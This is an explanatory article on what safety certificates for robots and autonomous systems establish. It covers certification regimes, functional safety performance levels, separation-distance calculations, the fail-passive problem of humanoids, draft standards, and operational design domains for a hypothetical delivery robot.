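# Safety certification of robots and autonomous systems: what a certificate can establish about behaviour in open environments

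## What a safety certificate is and who issues it

A safety certificate is a formal statement by a named body that a defined system meets defined safety requirements under stated conditions. Industrial machines, cars and aircraft have long needed one, or a manufacturer's declaration in its place. Governments now ask for the same for driverless cars and for delivery robots that travel on pavements. Most people who rely on a certificate, including factory buyers, city officials, insurers and pedestrians, could not check the machine themselves.

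South Korea certifies pavement robots of up to 500 kg and 15 km/h, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baemin, Countdown to Deployment of Delivery Robots on Site*. A body designated by the industry ministry checks sixteen items. These include speed control, emergency stopping, obstacle detection and crossing a road, and a robot must pass all of them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Newbility Expands Nationwide with Safety-Certified Autonomous Robots*. A robot that passes gains the legal standing of a pedestrian, with access to pavements and crossings. Dilly, a delivery robot from Woowa Brothers, was the sixth to pass. Before the law changed, such robots could run only in limited areas under an experimental exemption.

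A robot of this kind might be certified for dry pavements, then reach one that a burst water main has left under ten centimetres of water. Whether the certificate has any bearing on what happens next depends on what the certification body attested.

### The basic vocabulary

Most of the terms come from two worldwide federations of national standards bodies, ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of that harm. The probability depends on how often people are exposed, how often the hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Water that hides the edge of a kerb is a hazard for the delivery robot and for anyone standing beside it. The risk depends on how often robots meet such water, how often they tip over, whether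 a person is close enough to be hit, and how much the robot weighs.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard as a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that includes guidance on how to prove compliance. It reserves the word "regulation" for rules set by an acknowledged authority.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) reserves the word "certification" for a statement by a third party, meaning someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. A statement by the provider is called a "declaration". A certification body is a private or public organisation that assesses a system and issues the certificate. Certification bodies can themselves be accredited, which means that an accreditation body attests that they are competent, impartial and consistent in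 a particular kind of assessment. Accreditation can show that a laboratory is able to run a braking test properly, but it is not evidence about any particular robot's brakes.

Three further terms describe how governments let products onto the market or the street. In type approval, a government authority approves a design before sale, and the approval covers every unit built to that design. In self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, and no authority approves it beforehand. An operating permit allows a company to run its systems in public, within limits that the issuing authority can tighten without requiring a change to the design.

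Certification has a legal result, but much of the evidence behind it is ordinary engineering science, so Fisher and colleagues overstate a little when they call it a legal rather than a scientific assessment. A Korean delivery robot, for example, counts as a pedestrian once it is certified, even though the machine has not changed. However, the assurance in a statement of conformity, as ISO/IEC put it, "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

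### One sentence with six blanks

Certificates range from a single page to a thick file, but all of them can be summarised in one sentence: *on this date, this body judged, from this evidence, that this configuration, used under these conditions, meets these requirements*. Each part of that sentence limits what the certificate establishes. For the imaginary robot, it might read, "On 3 March a test laboratory judged, from sixteen track tests and the maker's risk analysis, that the Model D robot with software version 4.2, carrying up to 20 kg at walking pace on dry pavements, meets the national standard for pavement robots."

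The **configuration** is the hardware, software and settings that the body examined. It does not include version 4.3, which the maker sends to the fleet overnight, or tyres from another supplier. Inspectors need to be able to check whether a machine matches its certificate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, therefore requires a machine to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely.

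The flooded pavement falls outside the **conditions of use**, which engineers of automated vehicles call the operational design domain. The robot may cross it without trouble, but the laboratory has not assessed whether it can. The harder question is who keeps the robot out of the water. If the maker leaves that to the operator, the operator may see a clear forecast and send the robot out, and the limit to dry pavements then protects nobody. If the maker builds in a detector for standing water, detecting water and stopping becomes a requirement that a laboratory can test. Two certificates could therefore state the same limit to dry pavements but offer very different protection when a water main bursts.

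European law limits how far a manufacturer can narrow the conditions of use it has to consider. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must meet the requirements both in its intended use and in conditions "which can reasonably be foreseen", and the manufacturer must allow for misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. Light rain is therefore hard to exclude, because a shopkeeper can easily be expected to send the robot out in drizzle against the instructions. It is less clear whether a burst water main is foreseeable, and the manufacturer is the first to decide.

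The requirements cover only the hazards that somebody wrote down, so a robot can meet all of them and still have a weakness that nobody considered when writing them. This can happen even when no part of the robot is broken. For example, its camera may work perfectly while its software mistakes the sky's reflection in water for open ground. Engineers call this a performance limitation, a way that a system with no fault can still act unsafely.

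The evidence behind a certificate is finite. A laboratory that runs sixteen tests observes the robot in sixteen sets of circumstances and can only infer how it would behave in others. If the laboratory tested obstacle detection with a dummy adult on an overcast afternoon, it has to judge from that result whether the robot would detect a toddler at dusk.

**Who judged** matters because two competent bodies can read the same file and disagree, and because the applicant commonly pays the certifier. The **date** matters because a certificate can reflect only what could have been known by then. It does not account for later accident reports, a brake that has since worn, a new cycle lane on the route or a new edition of the standard. Under the revised text of the UN's 1958 Agreement on vehicle regulations (United Nations, 2016), a regulation before and after an amendment counts as two separate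 versions. ISO/IEC call the repeated checks that keep a statement valid after its date "surveillance".

### How five regimes fill the blanks

The CE marking on a machine is the manufacturer's statement that the machine conforms to European law. For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the risk assessment, compiles the technical file, signs the declaration and affixes the marking without involving an outside body. It must involve a notified body, an assessment body with official standing under EU law, for a short list of machine types, including systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. For a longer list, which includes devices that detect the presence of people, the manufacturer can do without a notified body only if it follows recognised standards covering all the relevant requirements. When a notified body has taken part,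 its number follows the letters CE. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that these rules apply from 20 January 2027, when the Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006.

Under the 1958 Agreement, a country's public approval authority grants vehicle type approval by declaring that a type of vehicle or part conforms to a given UN regulation. The authority may designate technical services to do the testing on its behalf. The manufacturer then certifies that each unit it sells is identical to the approved type. Other countries that apply the same regulation have to accept the approval without asking for further tests or documents.

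In the United States, by contrast, the federal government does not approve vehicles before sale, according to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which cover a relatively small part of the vehicle. They also have considerable freedom over the evidence they use. In a December notice, NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the official test procedures govern the agency's own compliance testing, and that a manufacturer need not even design a vehicle so that those tests can be run on it. The standards have so far not covered how well an automated system drives. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists performance requirements for such systems among the work the agency has begun.

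California covers some of this with operating permits, which a company obtains in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules for these permits in April. Aviation has the most demanding procedure of the five. The aviation authority agrees with the manufacturer which airworthiness rules apply to a new design, monitors the analyses and the ground and flight tests, and issues a type certificate with operating limitations. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before it flies.

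| | CE marking of machinery (EU) | Type approval (UN 1958 Agreement) | Self-certification (US) | Driverless permit (California) | Aircraft type certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Configuration** | Machine model or series, with its safety-relevant software | Vehicle or part type; every unit identical | Each vehicle or item of equipment sold | A company's vehicles: hardware, software and operations | The approved type design |
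| **Conditions of use** | Intended use and reasonably foreseeable conditions | Those behind each regulation's test methods | Those behind each federal standard | Road operation, within any limits on place, speed, weather and fleet size | Operating limitations attached to the certificate |
| **Requirements** | Essential health and safety requirements | One version of a UN regulation | Federal standards for parts of the vehicle | State safety criteria | Airworthiness rules fixed for the design |
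| **Evidence** | Risk assessment and technical file | Tests and inspections; checks on production | The manufacturer's choice | 50,000 test miles per phase (500,000 for heavy vehicles) and a safety case, a structured safety argument | Analysis, ground tests and flight tests |
| **Who judged** | Manufacturer; notified body for some listed types | National approval authority | Manufacturer | Department of Motor Vehicles | Aviation authority |
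| **Date** | Before sale | Before sale | Before sale; regulator may test later | Stage by stage, before each new phase | Before the design enters service |

More than one of these statements can apply to the same vehicle. For a driverless taxi in San Francisco, the manufacturer itself certifies that the equipment meets federal standards, and the operator holds a state permit to run it. The permit deals with how and where the car drives, so it is the statement relevant to a flooded street.

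The five regimes can be ranked by how independent the assessor is, with American self-certification at the bottom. That ranking is useful to a factory that wants to know whether the tests were honest. It is much less useful for judging how a robot will behave in a flood, because independence makes a certificate more trustworthy without extending the conditions it covers. A strict public authority that approves a robot for dry pavements has not assessed it on wet ones, any more than a manufacturer that signs its own declaration has.

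### Fixed surroundings and open environments

Machine certification developed around equipment that stays where its owner puts it. A welding robot in a factory cell, for example, works on a level floor under constant lighting, and parts arrive in the same position every time. A fence keeps people out, and opening its gate cuts the power. An engineer can write this robot's conditions of use on a page or two and leave out little that matters, because the factory built the surroundings to fit the description. If the surroundings change, such as when someone leaves a pallet where a person could use it to climb the fence, the owner can correct them so that the certificate describes the real situation again.

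People are part of those surroundings too. ISO/IEC observe in their guide that employers can often control risk further in a workplace than is possible in a home or a public place, because they train workers and require them to follow procedures and wear protective equipment. Pedestrians who pass a delivery robot have no such training. Long experience with the same kinds of machine also helped. When the European Commission decides which machines need outside assessment, it must consider accident data for at least the previous four years, which is plentiful for circular saws and presses but doesn't exist for a new type of robot.

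An open environment is one whose relevant conditions cannot all be listed when the system is designed, such as a public road or a home. An environment can be open even if it is indoors. A family kitchen may contain a toddler, a wet floor, a glass door and a dog that was not there last week, whereas the owner of a fenced outdoor test track can describe it almost completely. A broad phrase such as "all weather conditions" does not remove the difficulty, because a test engineer who has to turn it into trials still needs to know about black ice under a leaking gutter, wet leaves over a drain, low sun on a wet surface, and the crowd that steps off the kerb to get round the same puddle as the robot. After a burst water main, a laboratory could add standing water up to some depth to the certificate, but other conditions that nobody had listed would still occur on the street.

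Some safety requirements depend less than others on where a robot operates. Whether a delivery robot's battery catches fire on the charger, or its stop button cuts the motor, depends little on which street it is in. How well it sees a kerb, judges its stopping distance and predicts where a child will run depends on the conditions at each point along the street. A certificate for a delivery robot covers both kinds of requirement, usually without distinguishing them, though the robot is useful because of the second kind. Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards have little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty, the situation "where autonomy is more needed, but also more dangerous".

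The limits of the conditions also change, because companies want them to. NHTSA encountered this when it exempted automated vehicles from its standards. It used to set one fixed list of terms, if any, for an exempted vehicle's whole life. It now says that approach is often impractical for automated vehicles, because a small, slow service in one neighbourhood can grow into one with entirely different capabilities.

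### Three readings of "certified safe"

If the maker prints "certified safe" on the robot's lid, a test engineer will take the words to mean that the robot met a standard. A risk analyst will take them to mean that its risk is below some level, and a passer-by will probably take them to mean that the robot won't hurt anyone.

The engineer's reading, that the laboratory ran the tests and the robot passed, is the easiest to check because it concerns a past event. It remains true even if the standard was poor or the robot later falls over in the water.

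To estimate risk, the analyst has to include how often the robot will meet people, kerbs and floods, and those figures are hard to get for a new product in an open environment. The analyst also needs a level to compare the estimate with. ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. Measurement alone cannot settle that level, and two cities could reasonably set it differently for the same robot.

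Whether a robot meets a standard and whether its risk is tolerable are separate questions. A robot might pass all sixteen items and still be too dangerous in a town of steep, icy streets, while another might fail over a detail of its controls that hardly affects safety. European law links the two by presuming that a machine that conforms to the recognised standards meets the essential requirements, as far as those standards cover them. The UN vehicle forum's regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, is closer to the analyst's reading. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers will have to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.

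ISO/IEC's guide for writers of standards defines "safe" as protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. Nobody certifies protection from all hazards, which the guide says the public often mistakenly takes the word to mean. The guide advises writers to avoid the word where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". South Korea's robot law, in the text from the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources (2025), has a chapter on certifying outdoor robots, with articles on granting and revoking the certificate and on the obligation to buy insurance.

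## Certifying safety functions: from fenced robot arms to humanoids

Engineers developed functional safety, the usual method of certifying robots, on machines such as welding robots in fenced cells. They have since applied it to unfenced arms and mobile robots, and are now trying it on humanoids. They identify a few functions that prevent injuries, such as stopping the arm when someone opens the gate, and show that each will work when needed, with a stated reliability. They do not try to show that everything the robot does is safe.

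The rest of the robot's software needs no such proof, provided it cannot interfere with the safety functions. A factory can therefore obtain a certificate for an arm whose control program nobody fully understands, as long as a small separate system can always stop the arm.

### The method step by step

Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to lift castings from a press onto a conveyor, beside a passage that workers use all day. The engineers first identify the hazards, such as the arm hitting someone in the passage, trapping a hand against the press or dropping a casting. They estimate how severe and how likely each injury would be, and look for ways to remove each hazard, perhaps by moving the passage. They then decide which of the remaining hazards the control system must address.

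A safety function specifies a trigger, a response and a condition for starting again. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines one for a small work cell. When anyone interrupts a light curtain (a row of light beams across the opening) or presses the emergency stop, the robot must come to a stable standstill, and it may not move again until an operator resets it by hand. The light curtain is the main protection. The emergency stop counts only as a supplement, which makes sense because somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button.

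Next, the engineers decide how reliable each function must be. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. The required level depends on whether the injury would be serious, whether people are exposed often or for long, and whether they could avoid the harm. The arm beside the passage could injure someone seriously, and people pass it all day, so the function protecting them needs level d if they would have a fair chance of stepping back and level e otherwise. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, instead has four safety integrity levels (SIL), which IEC 62061 adapts to machinery. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour.

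| Performance level (ISO 13849-1) | Integrity level (IEC 61508) | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to a dangerous failure, at the worst rate allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 1 year of continuous running |
| b | SIL 1 | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | about 11 years |
| c | SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | about 38 years |
| d | SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | about 114 years |
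| e | SIL 3 | below 1 in 10 million | about 1,140 years |

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to work when someone needs it. It leads to injury only if a person also enters the robot's area before the fault is found. The rates apply to one function on one machine, so the expected number of failures grows with the size of the fleet. A thousand robots that each run for 4,000 hours a year accumulate four million hours, so at level d their owner should expect between 0.4 and 4 dangerous failures of that function a year.

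The engineers then choose an architecture that can reach the required level. A single switch that cuts the motor's power fails dangerously if its contacts weld together. Two switches in series still cut the power if one welds, and a circuit that checks both can reveal the fault before the second one fails. ISO 13849-1 classifies such arrangements into categories B and 1 to 4. Engineers combine the category with the average time before a channel fails dangerously, the share of dangerous failures that the self-checks detect, and the protection against a common cause, such as overheating, that would disable both channels at once. From these they obtain a probability of dangerous failure per hour, which determines the performance level.

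Ding and colleagues show the calculation for a Siemens emergency stop, which they split into detection (the button), evaluation (a safety controller) and reaction (two contactors, heavy switches that cut the power). The evaluation part contributes 5 dangerous failures per billion hours: 2 from the processor, 1 from the input module and 2 from the output module. The detection part contributes about 0.9 under ISO 13849-1 but only about 0.12 under IEC 62061. Both values are well within the range for the top level, so the difference has no practical effect here. But because two accepted standards give values more than sevenfold apart for the same button, the figures are better treated as results of a convention than as measurements.

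The last step is to test the finished function. Testers disconnect wires, short-circuit one channel against the other, time the stop with the heaviest load and check that the robot stays still until the reset. These tests don't confirm the failure rate, because that would take ten million hours of testing. The rate is calculated from data on the components, and the testers check that the hardware matches the design used in that calculation.

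### ISO 10218 and the arm without a fence

ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working cell. The 2011 edition came before factories commonly let people work beside a moving arm, so in 2016 ISO published a separate technical specification for this kind of work, ISO/TS 15066, which set limits on force, pressure and speed. The 2025 revision took much of that specification into the standard itself. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the revision with the old texts.

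According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision also states explicitly the functional safety requirements that the old edition often left implied, and sorts robots into new classes with their own requirements and test methods. It adds cybersecurity requirements as far as they affect safety, since someone who can change a speed limit over the network can undo a safety function. Manufacturers must allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse.

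For open environments, the standard's exclusions matter more than ISO's additions. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the exclusions include service robots that interact with the public, consumer products for the home, medical robots, extreme climates and applications on mobile platforms. The standard also treats the arm as partly completed machinery, which becomes a complete machine only when an integrator installs it. A certificate for the arm alone therefore does not establish how far the arm stands from the passage, what tool it carries or how fast it moves in a particular factory.

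A factory can protect people from an unfenced robot in four ways, which *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The robot can stop and stay monitored while a person is in its space. A worker can guide it by hand. Its force can be limited so that contact does not injure anyone. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far away people are, and the robot slows or stops as they approach. This fourth method depends most directly on an assumption about what people will do.

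### The distance to an assumed person

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot cell where a laser scanner monitors two areas of the floor. When the outer area is clear, the arm runs at its normal speed. As a person approaches through the outer area, the arm slows in proportion to the distance, and it stops when the person reaches the inner area.

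The inner boundary has to be far enough out that the arm is at rest before the person can touch it. The standard formula adds up everything that shortens the gap in the meantime:

*distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + margins*

The margins allow for how far an arm or hand can reach into the sensing field before the scanner detects it, and for errors in the positions of the person and the robot. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* gives the robot's position error as typically 0.1 mm, which is small enough to ignore. The error in the person's position can be much larger because it depends on a scanner with limited resolution.

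Suppose an arm moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s, needs another 0.3 s to stop and travels 0.15 m while braking, with margins of 0.2 m. If the cell does not measure the person's speed, engineers use 1.6 m/s, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes that value as the default human walking speed. The required separation distance is then 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 m. The person's movement accounts for 0.64 m of this, more than the other terms combined.

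If the person runs at 3 m/s, the same formula gives 1.65 m. In a cell built for 1.09 m, someone running straight at the arm would meet it about 0.29 s after crossing the boundary. If the arm brakes evenly, it would still be moving towards the runner at nearly 0.4 m/s. This calculation assumes that the scanner makes no error and the person does not reach forward, so the real collision could be worse. The margins would cover a person moving at about 2.1 m/s, but only if they were not needed for anything else.

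The certificate for this cell therefore holds only if people walk rather than run. This is reasonable in a factory, where the employer can forbid running. The designer could instead assume that people move at 3 m/s, but the protected circle around the arm would cover 2.3 times as much floor, and the robot would stop for many people only passing by. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, find that the usual assumption of constant human speed already causes unnecessary stops. They propose a controller that also uses the person's measured acceleration. On a pavement or in a home, nobody can enforce a walking pace, so the designer has to choose between a robot that often stops unnecessarily and a speed limit in the safety calculation that some people will exceed.

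### What the failure rates count

Suppose the runner does get hurt. An investigator who examines the cell may find that the scanner detected the runner, the controller sent the stop command and the brakes worked, each within its rated time. In that case, no dangerous failure has occurred, and the cell still meets level d.

The hourly failure rate behind a performance level covers only hardware faults, such as a welded contact, a dead sensor or a frozen processor. Software does not wear out, so the standards address its faults by prescribing how developers must specify, write, review and test the code, with stricter requirements at higher levels. A performance level is therefore a judgement about both hardware and software.

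Neither part deals with a function that works as designed but is wrong for the situation. The runner is one example, and performance limitations are another. These limitations hardly arise with a light curtain, because almost any solid object breaks a beam, but they become important once engineers replace the curtain with cameras and learned software, as *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* proposes for locating people around an arm. A neural network can run on flawless level d hardware and still miss someone crouching behind a crate. ISO 21448, written for road vehicles, deals with that problem separately.

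The work cell in Ding and colleagues shows how this affects what a certificate includes. Their robot has a laser sensor that stops it in front of obstacles, which is surely useful to people nearby. However, they had no performance level for the sensor and could not show that it was independent of the other systems, so they left it out of the safety argument. The certifiable protection is a light curtain on the cell's one open side. Like the laser sensor, much of what would help a robot in an open environment is hard to certify by this method.

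### When cutting the power is itself a hazard

The method relies on a safe state that the machine can always reach. For a fixed arm, this is usually a standstill without power, with brakes holding the joints. If a wire breaks or a controller fails, the power goes off and the arm stops. Engineers can certify such a stop with two contactors because stopping the arm requires little more than cutting its power.

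A two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors and balancing software are running. If a contactor cuts the power mid-stride, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. They tried to locate it exactly by building everything around a humanoid from certified parts and seeing what was left over.

In one study, a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid, walked between two stations in a 3 m by 1.5 m cell and moved a one-inch cube. A safety controller monitored a light curtain and an emergency stop, and sent the stop command to the robot over a wireless link with its own error checks. If the link failed, the robot was supposed to stand still. Established methods could supply a failure rate for every part up to the point where the command left the controller, but for none after it. A program on the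 G1's ordinary onboard computer received the command and passed it to the manufacturer's balancing software, and neither the computer nor the software had a safety rating. Because the failure rate of a safety function is the sum of the rates of its parts, no rate or performance level can be given for the whole function, however good the controller is.

The robot's stopping time also varies. With both feet on the ground it may be able to halt almost at once, but on one foot it first has to put the other down. In the separation formula, each extra half second of stopping time adds 0.8 m for the approaching person, not counting the robot's own movement. A designer who also wants to allow for a fall has to add roughly the robot's height. A research group cited by Ding and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely and to intervene before that becomes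 impossible. This could well prevent falls, but the network outputs a degree of confidence, and there is no accepted way to convert that into a failure rate.

Agility Robotics, an American maker of humanoids for warehouses, ran into the same problem in practice. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, it gave its robot Digit an external safety controller, and Digit would fall when it lost communication with the controller. Agility later put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, in which the motors keep their power until the robot has come to rest, rather than losing it immediately as in a category 0 stop. The controller's safety functions correspond to performance level d, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. This is an improvement, since the controller can intervene when the main software makes a bad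 decision. But a level d controller can only order a controlled stop, and the robot still has to keep its balance to carry it out. Agility judged the result insufficient to protect people nearby, and kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

In September 2026 Agility presented Digit 5, which is meant to work near people without barriers. It uses new sensors and AI software to recognise people and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sitting down is a sensible response to the fail-passive gap, because a seated robot has a shorter distance to fall. But the robot still needs power and balance while it sits down, and its detection of people now depends on learned software, which has performance limitations.

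### Standards that are still drafts

None of the established robot standards covers a walking robot in a factory. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply to industrial settings.

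The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It will apply to legged or wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), an account from inside the working group. Publication is therefore likely around mid-2028. The standard will cover only industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A second part, on building such robots into particular applications, is to follow.

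The relevant standard for robots in homes and public places is the revision of ISO 13482, which will replace the 2014 edition. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both personal and commercial use and includes conditions for physical contact between robots and people. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025. More than a year later it was still unpublished, as were four other ISO texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots, according to a September 2026 survey in Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). The same humanoid can fall under different standards depending on whether it works on a production line or serves customers, so a buyer has to decide how the robot will be used before asking for a certificate.

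Publishing the revision may not settle much for homes. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) that the revision acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions but gives no binding criteria or test methods for them. Lee thinks the difficulty lies in the interaction, because the robot changes what people do, and their reactions change what the robot perceives next. A robot that was safe only without children, visitors, pets and clutter would be of little use in a home. This is the same problem as with walking speed, but it involves many assumptions instead of one. A committee could set a faster default walking speed for homes, but it is hard to see what default it could set for how a confused elderly person reacts when a robot offers an arm.

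China is moving faster. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed formulating at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that by October the market regulator had approved six national standards, including one on how humanoids perceive their environment. The perception standard is recommended rather than compulsory, as the "GB/T" in its number indicates.

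### Three humanoid certificates, blank by blank

Some humanoids already have certificates. RoboticsTomorrow's *World's First* carries a release from the Chinese company AiMOGA about "full CE certification" for its humanoid Mornine. China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products* covers the A3 Ultra from AgiBot, another Chinese maker. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* describes a field inspection of Digit at a customer's site, which New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* dates to November 2025. All three are announcements or rest on them, and a certificate would normally contain more detail. But most buyers and journalists will read these accounts rather than the certificates, so it matters how many of the six blanks they fill.

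| | Mornine (AiMOGA) | A3 Ultra (AgiBot) | Digit (Agility Robotics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Configuration** | Model name only | Model name only | Digit as installed at one site; version not given |
| **Conditions of use** | Not given | Not given | One e-commerce fulfilment centre |
| **Requirements** | EU machinery and radio rules; EN 18031 on cybersecurity and data protection | EU radio rules; electrical, mechanical and functional safety, with no standard named | "Established safety standards" and the employer's general duty under US law |
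| **Evidence** | Tests of structure, power, lidar, communications and other modules | Not described | On-site check for mechanical, shock and interaction hazards |
| **Who judged** | TÜV Rheinland | TÜV Rheinland | A laboratory recognised by the US workplace safety agency OSHA; not named |
| **Date** | September 2025 | September 2026 | November 2025 |

TÜV Rheinland is an established testing organisation, and there is no reason to doubt that Mornine passed its tests. But two of the three certifications concern radio equipment, cybersecurity and data protection. The third covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety, but the release gives no safety function or performance level for it. The release also omits whether the robot may move among untrained people, although Mornine already works in car dealerships open to the public in Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. A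 dealer could easily assume that "full CE certification" covers using the robot around customers.

The announcement about the A3 Ultra is vaguer still. A functional safety certificate means little unless it states the function and the level. It might cover every way the robot could hurt someone, or only the emergency stop button. The announcement also gives no conditions of use, although TÜV Rheinland presented the certificates at a consumer electronics fair in Berlin, which may suggest that the robot is fit for the home.

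Digit's inspection has the narrowest scope, which makes it the easiest to interpret. A laboratory inspected the robot where it worked. Agility acknowledges that such evaluations are "site-specific", and it has kept its deployed robots behind barriers. The inspection therefore shows that one installation, with its robot, barriers and procedures, satisfied an inspector. It does not support Agility's broader conclusion that Digit is "ready for real-world applications" and "regulatory-approved". OSHA's recognition of the laboratory does not amount to approval of the robot, and a warehouse with another layout would need its own evaluation.

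The result also can't be assumed to hold for Digit 5, because barriers helped protect people in the earlier deployments. According to Humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter*, Agility has joined an inspection programme run by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which will evaluate Agility's software, computing systems and cybersecurity against standards including IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. The programme prepares companies for certification by bodies such as TÜV Rheinland but does not replace it. NVIDIA also supplies the computer that Digit 5 uses to detect people, so a buyer has good reason to wait for the outside body's certificate and then check whether it covers the robot without barriers.

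## Describing the conditions a certificate covers

The announcements for two of the humanoids, Mornine and the A3 Ultra, did not state the conditions of use. Engineers of automated vehicles specify such conditions in an operational design domain (ODD), which lists road types, weather, light, speeds and other conditions. An engineer can compare any situation with the list to determine whether it falls inside or outside the ODD.

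ISO 34503, a standard for automated road vehicles (ISO, 2023), distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD) from two other domains. The target operational domain describes the place where somebody wants to use the vehicle, such as a particular city centre. The current operational domain is whatever surrounds the vehicle at this moment. Before deployment, the developer should compare the ODD with what the city or operator needs. The vehicle needs extra safety measures for any conditions in the city centre that the ODD leaves out. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover everything that can occur in the target domain, so it asks for objective boundaries and a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle crosses one.

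### A domain for a delivery robot

ISO's list of attributes has three main branches. Scenery includes zones, junctions, temporary structures, and the drivable area with its geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Much of this developed from PAS 1883, a list that the British standards body BSI published in 2020. *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard, and adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users. Other fields are adapting the idea. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), for example, proposes a framework for farming.

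ISO wrote its headings for roads, but most of them also apply to pavements. A small domain for the imaginary Model D delivery robot might look like this. The last column lists what the robot would need to detect that a limit no longer holds.

| Attribute | Inside the domain | What the robot needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Mapped pavements in two named districts | Satellite position and map |
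| Surface | Dry paving, asphalt or concrete | Camera, or a sensor for water |
| Geometry | At least 1.5 m wide, slope up to 8% | Map and tilt sensor |
| Edge | Kerbs up to 5 cm high | Camera or laser scanner |
| Junctions | Crossings with pedestrian signals | Map; camera for the signal |
| Temporary structures | No roadworks or scaffolding | Camera |
| Rainfall | None | Rain sensor |
| Wind | Gusts up to 10 m/s | Wind sensor or weather service |
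| Illumination | Daylight or working street lamps | Light sensor |
| Connectivity | Data link with a delay under 0.3 s | Timing of messages |
| Traffic agents | Pedestrians, wheelchairs, dogs on leads | Camera and learned software |
| Subject vehicle | Walking pace, load up to 20 kg | Wheel and load sensors |

A situation is inside the domain only if it satisfies every row. A burst water main fails one row, which puts the robot outside its domain even if the street is mapped and the afternoon is sunny. A slope of 7.9% is inside the domain but close to the boundary. ISO wants testers to also try scenarios at and beyond the boundary, partly to confirm that nobody can use the system outside its domain.

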